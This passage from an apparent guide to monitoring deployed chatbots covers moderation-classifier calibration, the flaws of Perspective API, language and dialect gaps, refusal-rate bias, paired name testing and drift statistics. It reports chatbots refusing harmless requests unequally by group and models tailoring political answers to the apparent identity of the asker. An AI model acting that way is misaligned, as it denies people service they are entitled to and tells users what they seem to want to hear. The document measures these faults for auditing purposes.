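Each category of harm also needs its own threshold. Missing an insult usually does less harm than missing instructions for self-harm, and OpenAI's published results show that classifiers are better at some categories than others. Scores may not be comparable between categories either. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* warns customers of its moderation service that a score of 0.7 for one hate symbol may not mean the same as 0.7 for another. It recommends using labelled data from the customer's own use to choose each threshold.

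An update to the classifier can make its thresholds and error estimates out of date. Pinterest tests every new version of its labelling model against expert-labelled examples, because recall varied by more than ten percentage points between models. It also refreshes those examples, because posts and policies change. A deployer that regularly rescores old replies to catch unannounced updates to a hosted classifier should include its labelled sample in those replies.

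### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 should be harmful. To check this, a team can sort labelled replies into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its share of harmful replies.

Researchers often summarise the result as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group verdicts by the classifier's confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

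ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 900 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 100 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 40% are right. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065.

Accurate classifiers can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model. A high score from such a classifier is therefore a weak reason to skip human review.

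An average calibration error can also hide large errors on one type of content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how well general models were calibrated as moderators, and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's error was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, which it often flagged with high confidence. OLMo had the lowest average error but missed more harmful content than any other model tested. Teams should therefore measure calibration separately for harmful and harmless replies.

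Some guards leave little room to choose a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. Limiting false positives to 1% left the guard with only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, and dividing its raw scores by a single constant cut this to 1.5%.

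OpenAI calibrates the scores from its moderation endpoint to reflect how likely content is to belong in a category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. But scores calibrated on one mix of text may not be calibrated on another, especially one where harmful text is much rarer.

### Perspective API

The best-documented example of these problems is Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the conversation. Publishers such as the *New York Times* used Perspective to moderate readers' comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. AI developers also used it to remove abusive text from training data and to score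 their models' outputs. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, which users have interpreted in different ways. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) took a score of 0.6 to mean that six out of ten people found the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score reflects the model's confidence under that even split.

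Toxic replies are much rarer in real traffic than in an even mix of toxic and harmless texts. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in the even mix, the chance would fall below 1% in traffic where one reply in 1,000 is toxic. A 90% chance is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Those odds apply when toxic and harmless texts are equally common, and they become 9 to 999 when harmless texts are 999 times as common.

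Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. It could have rated a long chatbot reply as non-toxic even if the reply became abusive in its third paragraph.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed how much this mattered. They took RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings that tests whether language models continue them with abusive text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023, the number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49%, by their account. (The counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%.)

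A company that charted its chatbot's toxicity over those years could have seen a large improvement without changing the chatbot. On HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, rescoring the same stored outputs from 37 models moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark owners to rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and to rescore all the earlier models if the control scores have changed.

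Perspective made more mistakes with some groups' language than with others'. In its first year, it scored the phrase "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic (Fortune, 2017). Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. It also missed abuse in some languages. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so with a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would have flagged only the English version.

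Researchers could measure these gaps, but Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data, so Hartmann and colleagues could not tell whether the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw had caused them. Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade models also made its errors harder to notice, because a model that had learned those errors would score well.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Until then, a deployer that still uses Perspective can score the same stored replies with both Perspective and its replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which would help with the comparison if the deployer can obtain the original texts.

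Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, including training data and its own tests for bias. Its closed competitors have faced far less scrutiny, so its longer list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse than they are. Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, though its results were poor in absolute terms.

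### Accuracy by language and dialect today

Newer classifiers have many of the same weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that criticised hate, and missed hate that contained no slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

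Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that an open toxicity model from Unitary scored text in African-American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard American English. Such a gap is hard to interpret unless the two sets of text are equally rude, and audits of chatbots have the same problem.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) avoided this problem by having members of the affected communities judge 300 posts that contained slurs. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, perhaps partly because it was designed for conversations with chatbots rather than standalone posts. For an anti-Black slur, most of the models tested matched the community's labels no better than chance. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to allow reclaimed slurs improved its results but also lowered the scores of hateful posts, so the model was more likely to miss real abuse.

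Accuracy also varies between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as those quoting it to criticise it, and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table gives results for the two largest guard models in four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard (8 billion): harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
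|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models missed the most hate in Hindi, but they also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in that language, so a report that covered only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look the best served. The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than a smaller version at telling hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages grew.

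Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells moderation software, and they tested the guard models outside their intended task. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so false-alarm rates on ordinary chatbot replies should be much lower. The differences between languages are still large enough to take seriously, and other tests point the same way:

- *Missed abuse.* On toxic prompts in many languages, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 29%, according to *SingGuard* (2026).
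- *False alarms.* The smaller version of the guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) flagged roughly two-thirds of safe prompts in Indian and Southeast Asian languages.
- *Local varieties.* On Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports an F1 of 64.0% for OpenAI's moderation model and 87.1% for the paper's own classifier, which its developers built for local use.

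### Testing a classifier by group

To test a classifier by group, a team needs harmful and harmless examples in each language or dialect, preferably written by native speakers, because translated English sentences mainly test how the classifier handles translations. Sabadin and colleagues recommend pairing harmful and harmless examples that share as much wording as possible, such as the same slur used in an attack and in solidarity. The team then calculates the false-positive rate and the share of harmful examples missed for each group.

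Each rate needs a confidence interval. Sabadin and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For an observed error rate p in n examples, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 200 harmless English replies and 40 of 200 harmless Spanish ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rates are 6.6% to 14.9% for English and 15.0% to 26.1% for Spanish, so the gap is probably real. With only 50 replies in each language and the same error rates, the intervals would overlap widely.

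If other groups have a 10% error rate, about 200 examples per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group with a 20% error rate. Detecting a 15% rate takes about 800 per group. The team needs that many harmless examples from each group to compare false alarms, and as many harmful ones to compare misses. Sentences made from one template provide less information, because a classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong.

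Comparing the best and worst groups can be misleading when there are many groups. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the team tested 100 examples per language, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. To allow for this, the team can shuffle the results among the languages thousands of times and see how often a gap at least as large as the one it observed appears.

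A difference in the classifier's error rates between groups can look like bias in the chatbot. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless English replies and 3% of harmless Spanish ones, the chatbot will appear about three times as abusive in Spanish even if it behaves identically in both languages.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise the false alarm rates, but the classifier is still useful only if it can tell harmful text from harmless text in each one. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would correct for that difference, but in both languages the classifier was little better than chance at scoring hateful sentences above harmless ones. In such cases the team needs a better classifier or reviewers who speak the language.

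## Measuring bias in live outputs

Suppose a careers chatbot advises two graduates with the same degree and experience. It tells Emily to ask for a salary of $52,000 and Daniel to ask for $56,000, and gives both polite, sensible reasons. A moderation classifier would pass both replies because each looks acceptable on its own. The difference appears only when someone compares them, and even then one pair is weak evidence of bias, because the chatbot might have given Emily the higher figure on another run.

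### Unequal decisions, unequal service and stereotypes

| Kind of bias | Example | What a team can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal decisions | A support chatbot grants refunds more often to customers from some groups | Share of requests granted, by group |
| Unequal service | A shopping chatbot gives vaguer answers to people who write in a dialect | Refusal rate, accuracy and completeness, by group |
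| Stereotyped content | A chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John | How often replies differ in the direction of a stereotype |

A toxicity score is a poor measure of any of these, because all of them can occur without abusive language and toxicity classifiers have their own dialect biases.

Unequal refusals are especially easy to miss. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only one model, Llama 3.1, refused any of them. When asked how it would feel about, for example, renting the person a room, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

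The researchers then ran seven bias-scoring tools on the responses. A toxicity classifier flagged none of the 154 refusals. On one list of biased words, answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high on average as answers about Americans. The ratio fell to 1.95 when the researchers included the refusals, which contain few biased words. Including them therefore made Llama seem to treat North Koreans better, even though they were the group it refused more often. A second word list appeared to detect the gap in refusals only because it included "can", which the software found in "I can't".

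Only one small model refused anything, so the gap may be a different size in other models. But any tool that scores replies one at a time will miss such a gap, because a single refusal doesn't show how often other people are refused. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside bias scores for the remaining replies.

Counting refusals takes care. The researchers' search for phrases such as "I can't" at first missed 20 refusals because Llama had written them with a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the ratio of refusal rates on the prompts about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts a request for clarification as a refusal if it leaves the user without an answer. Its annotators checked the automatic labels against 504 responses. A team should probably count clarifications separately, because a support chatbot sometimes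 has good reason to ask for an order number.

When prompts are harmful, a lower refusal rate means less protection for the group they target. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared refusals of harmful prompts aimed at different groups. Requests targeting Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest refusal rates, while Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model. A team should therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones before comparing groups.

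### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a support chatbot receives 4,000 requests in Spanish and refuses 240 of them, or 6%. It receives 16,000 in English and refuses 720, or 4.5%. The two simplest measures of the gap are the difference between the rates and their ratio:

difference = 6% − 4.5% = 1.5 percentage points

ratio = 6% / 4.5% ≈ 1.33

The difference shows how many people the gap affects. If the chatbot had refused Spanish requests at the English rate, it would have refused 60 fewer of them. The ratio shows that the chatbot was a third more likely to refuse a Spanish request than an English one. A ratio alone can make a tiny problem sound serious, since 3 refusals in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000 is a ratio of three.

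To check whether chance could explain the gap, the team divides the difference by its standard error, using the overall refusal rate of 4.8%:

z = (0.060 − 0.045) / √(0.048 × 0.952 × (1/4,000 + 1/16,000)) ≈ 4.0

If the chatbot had the same underlying refusal rate in both languages, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 samples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be greater if a few hundred people sent most of the Spanish requests.

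Some teams also apply the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination in hiring. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 30% of its male applicants and 21% of its female applicants has a ratio of 70%, so it fails the test.

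The rule doesn't transfer well to refusals. The chatbot answers 94% of Spanish requests and 95.5% of English ones, a ratio of 98%, so it passes easily. If the team compares refusal rates instead, the English rate of 4.5% is 75% of the Spanish rate of 6%, and the chatbot seems to fail. A chatbot that answered every English request but refused one Spanish request in five would barely pass if the team compared answer rates.

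The rule also ignores sample size. If a chatbot answered nine of ten requests from one group and seven of ten from another, it would fail, even though the gap could easily be due to chance. Reporting both rates, the difference and its confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail.

### When the topic mix explains the gap

People who write in different languages may also ask about different things. Suppose the team sorts the requests into routine ones, such as tracking a parcel, and sensitive ones, such as questions about medicines or legal disputes.

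| | Routine: refused / total | Sensitive: refused / total | All: refused / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 48 / 2,400 (2%) | 192 / 1,600 (12%) | 240 / 4,000 (6%) |
| English | 240 / 12,000 (2%) | 480 / 4,000 (12%) | 720 / 16,000 (4.5%) |

Within each topic, the two languages have the same refusal rate. The overall gap exists only because 40% of Spanish requests are sensitive, compared with 25% of English ones. The team can show this with an adjusted rate, the rate each language would have if both had the same topic mix. Across all 20,000 requests, 28% are sensitive, so the adjusted rate is 0.72 × 2% + 0.28 × 12% = 4.8% in both languages.

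Adjustment can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the overall rates. If the chatbot refused 3% of routine requests in Spanish and 18% of sensitive ones, it would refuse Spanish speakers 1.5 times as often as English speakers on both kinds of topic. But if only 10% of the Spanish speakers' requests were sensitive, their overall refusal rate would be 4.5%, the same as in English.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that some groups appear more often in toxic prompts than in harmless ones in safety benchmarks, which inflated their refusal rates. After adjusting for toxicity, it still found gaps in refusal rates between groups of up to 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken.

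Adjusting for topic is fair if the topic is a good reason for the chatbot to behave differently and the topic labels are equally accurate for both groups. Neither condition is guaranteed. Suppose a keyword filter labels requests as sensitive and also makes the chatbot more cautious. Reviewers discover that 600 of the 1,600 "sensitive" Spanish requests were routine questions that contained a trigger word, while the English labels were correct. If the chatbot refused 12% of those 600, its true refusal rate for routine Spanish requests was 120 out of 3,000, or 4%, twice the English rate. Adjusting for the filter's labels would have hidden this disparity, even though the filter caused it.

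The chatbot may also be too cautious about sensitive topics. If half of its refusals on those topics are unnecessary, Spanish speakers get more unnecessary refusals, even though the chatbot applies the same rule to everyone. Sensitive topics account for four-fifths of all refusals in Spanish, compared with two-thirds in English. Whether this is unfair depends on how well justified the rule is, which a team cannot judge from refusal rates. The team should therefore report the raw and adjusted gaps together, and have people who speak each language read a sample of the refusals.

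### When deployers don't know who their users are

A deployer can easily detect the language of a request, but rarely knows the user's ethnicity, religion or disability, and often doesn't know their age or sex. Platforms such as Arize and Fiddler can chart results by group only if the deployer has recorded data to group them by.

Asking users is the most direct method. People can describe themselves more accurately than software can, but many will ignore the question, and those who distrust the company may be the least likely to answer. If 5% of users answered, a gap like the one between the Spanish and English requests would be measured from only 200 requests from one group and 800 from the other, and z would fall from 4.0 to 0.9. A company could improve on this by inviting a random sample of users to a short survey and paying them to complete it.

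Software can instead guess a user's group from their name. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out that names do not reliably reveal demographic attributes. Wrong guesses usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, especially for minorities.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users belong to a minority, and the chatbot refuses 6% of their requests and 4% of everyone else's. Software that infers whether users belong to the minority classifies 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 users, it labels 80 minority users and 180 others as minority, so fewer than a third of those labels are correct. The measured refusal rates are about 4.6% and 4.1%, which shrinks the gap from 2 percentage points to about half a point. If the software mostly recognises minority users whose names also make the chatbot more likely to refuse,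 the error could instead exaggerate the gap.

Guesses based on addresses can also mislead because neighbourhoods differ in more than ethnicity. A delivery company's chatbot might refuse more refunds in a mostly Hispanic district because deliveries there arrive late more often. The team would need to compare similar complaints, and it still would not know which complainants were Hispanic.

Language is a poor proxy for ethnicity, since many Hispanic Americans write to companies in English and many Spanish speakers are not Hispanic Americans. But a team can still compare how well a chatbot serves people in each language. If it serves people worse when they write in Spanish, the company should fix that, whatever their ethnicity. The comparison depends on the scoring tool working equally well in both languages.

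Inference from names is also more defensible when the name itself might cause the bias. A chatbot told only that a user is called Lakisha can respond only to what the name suggests, whether or not that is true of the user.

### European rules on sensitive data

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis to record someone's ethnicity, even to prevent discrimination. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and language are not special categories.

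The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models, which could include an ordinary support chatbot. The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also meet six conditions:

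- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see it, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
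- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties could cause problems for a deployer that sends its traces to a hosted observability platform. The deployer would be safer keeping the group labels on its own machines and exporting only totals. Before the law passed, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators to keep the permission narrow, according to the National Law Review.

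The new permission does not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems that are not high-risk. The requirement to consider synthetic data gives companies a good reason to start with tests that need no information about real users.

### Paired testing

In paired testing, a team sends the chatbot two prompts that differ only in a name or a term for a group, then compares the replies. Social scientists used the method before it was applied to chatbots. In a 2004 study that Eloundou and colleagues cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications to employers, and those with names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

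Because everything else in the prompt is the same, the topic mix cannot explain a difference. Suppose a team sends 1,000 requests to a chatbot twice, once signed Emily and once signed Lakisha. It refuses both versions of 20 requests, only Lakisha's version of 30 and only Emily's version of 12. The refusal rates are 5% and 3.2%. Only the 42 requests with different outcomes help to show whether the name matters. If it didn't, Lakisha's version should be the refused one in about half of them:

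z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

This is McNemar's test. Comparing the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples would give a z of about 2.0, so pairing makes the same amount of data more informative.

A result from two names might reflect something particular to those names, such as Emily's association with a certain age or class. It is better to use many names for each group, and to repeat each prompt because the chatbot's answers vary even when the name stays the same.

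Open-ended replies are harder to compare than refusals. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies to a request for project ideas suggest teaching projects and half suggest engineering projects, whoever asks. By chance, a quarter of pairs will give the woman teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. But another quarter will do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse pairs from the stereotyped ones:

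net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reverse pairs

The net rate here is zero. If men received engineering ideas 75% of the time and women still received them 50% of the time, 37.5% of pairs would match the stereotype and 12.5% would reverse it, giving a net rate of 25%.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of names

Eloundou and colleagues applied this method to 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, covering 66 common tasks. ChatGPT could store a user's name and had access to it in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers generated new replies as if the user had a typically male or female name, or one associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

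GPT-4o judged which pairs of replies reflected a harmful stereotype. When the researchers first told it which group received each reply, it labelled almost any difference harmful, even after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups and asking it to match each reply to the group a stereotype would suggest. They also showed it each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the reply that came first.

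For random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in the newer models. Requests to write a story produced the highest rates, over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the others. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in versions of several models from before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred replies.

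The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. The judge's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. Stereotypes were about twice as common when ChatGPT's memory feature supplied the name as when the user's custom instructions did, so a test that supplies names only through custom instructions could underestimate how common they are.

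The study also held the prompt constant, so it could not detect bias triggered by how different groups write or the subjects they raise. The models it tested are now old, but a deployer could apply the same method to its own prompts and a current model.

### Political bias

Paired tests can also compare political viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

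| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model as the judge and ran its models with a system prompt that asks for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test, though some of this agreement would occur by chance because most pairs were even-handed.

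The judges' ratings differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Judges can therefore miss polite evasions as well as unequal refusals, and their instructions should specify how to treat them.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Among those predecessors, o3 had the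 worst score, 0.138. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. This is one of the few published measurements of bias in live outputs, but it is a share of all responses, most of which are not about politics. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI does not give the size of the sample or the share of biased responses that the judge misses. By the rule of three, even a perfect judge that found no bias would have to check about 30,000 responses to support the 0.01% limit.

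The result can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave standard political questionnaires to six leading models and changed only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, they found that such tests partly measure how models adapt to the asker's apparent identity. A model that seems left-wing when a researcher tests it may therefore answer a conservative user differently. A team that tests for political bias should include several kinds of user and report the results for each separately.

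Another option is to ask users whether they notice a slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Perceptions matter if the aim is for people to trust the chatbot, but they also reflect users' own politics, so they can't replace checking what the replies contain.

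### Whether artificial pairs resemble real use

Critics of paired tests object that real users don't write neat prompts that differ by one word, and the evidence partly supports them. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of gender bias in occupations with three realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories. Across seven models, the least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict.

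Real products also use information that a test prompt leaves out. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and sent those questions to the same models through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in users' accounts. This measures how much answers vary and doesn't show that they were biased, but a test through the API could easily miss a difference that depends on a user's history.

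These findings are a reason to make the pairs more realistic. Wang and colleagues added simulated user profiles to the API prompts, and the recommendations then varied at least as much as those in real accounts, though not necessarily in the same way. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conversations with five user messages that never state the user's race, gender or age. One version of each conversation contains hints, such as foods, hobbies and cultural references, and the other contains neutral details. The chatbot's earlier replies are the same in both, so a difference in its final answer must come from the hints. GPT-4o wrote these conversations, so they are less natural than real ones.

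Unlike outside researchers, a deployer can build pairs from its own traffic. To investigate the Spanish refusals, it could draw 1,000 Spanish requests at random, remove personal details, translate them into English and send both versions to the current system with the same prompt and help articles. If the system refuses the Spanish versions more often, the language is probably contributing to the gap. If it refuses both equally often, the topics are a more likely explanation. A bilingual reviewer should check the translations, because a translator may correct the spelling or remove the slang that caused the refusal.

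Later messages are harder to test because the user might have responded differently to a different first reply, so replaying the rest of the conversation would no longer make sense. To test later messages, the deployer has to rely more on comparing live conversations, where it can measure the gap people experience but is less able to identify the cause.

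## Detecting drift in inputs and outputs

Calculating how much recent data differs from a baseline is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret because a large difference may be harmless, and some changes that do harm may barely show up in the data.

### Questions, answers and standards

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot. The table shows three kinds of change and whether the shop could detect each one without ground truth.

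| What changes | Example | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask | After a storm, questions about late parcels rise from 10% to 30% of traffic | Yes |
| What the model answers | After an edit to the system prompt, the chatbot refuses questions about customs duty that it used to answer | Yes, by comparing answers to similar questions |
| What counts as a good answer | The shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and the chatbot still says 30 | No, because the questions and answers look the same as before |

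*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. The new returns period is concept drift. The refusals about customs duty fit neither term, because both terms describe changes in the world around a fixed model. A chatbot's own behaviour can also change, after an edit or an unannounced update by the provider.

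A change in questions usually changes the answers too. The shop can check whether the answers have also changed for other reasons by adjusting for the mix of topics, as with refusal rates in different languages.

A recording fault can also look like drift. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a music service's records show less listening. Its users may have lost interest, or a failed database operation may have filled their activity counts with zeros.

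### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. It measures how far the shares of several categories have moved:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shop sorts the chatbot's replies into three types.

| Response type | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
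| Clarifying question | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Refusal | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.047 |

Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) takes this rule from a textbook by Lewis. By this rule, the chatbot is stable, even though refusals have grown by half and 500 more people in every 10,000 now leave without an answer.

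The rule works even less well for rare harms. If abusive replies rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, the PSI would be only about 0.006. A team should chart the rate of each serious problem separately rather than rely on one index for all outputs.

The population stability index (PSI) becomes infinite if a category is empty in only one period, for example when a new type of reply appears. Teams often avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If the new type makes up 2% of replies, it adds about 0.105 to the PSI when the zero is replaced with 0.01%, and about 0.057 when it is replaced with 0.1%.

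### Size and significance

A chi-squared test estimates whether chance could explain a change. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. With 10,000 replies this week, the shop would expect 7,000 answers, 2,000 clarifying questions and 1,000 refusals:

χ² = 1,000²/7,000 + 500²/2,000 + 500²/1,000 ≈ 518

With three categories, any value above about 6.0 is significant at the 5% level, so the test decisively rejects "no change". (This treats the baseline shares as exact. If they came from another sample of 10,000 replies, the statistic would be about 232, which is still overwhelming.)

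PSI measures the size of a change and the chi-squared test measures the evidence that there was one, so the PSI of 0.047 and the chi-squared value of 518 are consistent. With only 100 replies and the same percentages, PSI would still be 0.047, but chi-squared would fall to 5.2 and the test would not reject the hypothesis of no change.

If the shares of replies in three categories shift from 70%, 20% and 10% to 69.8%, 20.1% and 10.1%, a million replies give a chi-squared value of about 21. That is highly statistically significant, but few users would notice the difference. Busy services will therefore get significant results almost every day.

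Small samples cause the opposite problem for PSI. If a team sorts 100 replies from each of two periods into ten categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18, well above the 0.1 limit. It is better to decide in advance what size of change would matter, such as a rise of two percentage points in refusals, and use a test or confidence interval to check that the change is real.

### Comparing scores and lengths

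Toxicity scores and reply lengths are numbers, and sorting them into bands for PSI discards information. The table compares three common alternatives.

| Measure | What it calculates | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a p-value | Numerical measures in small samples |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far each distribution is from the average of the two | Categories, including any that are empty in one period |
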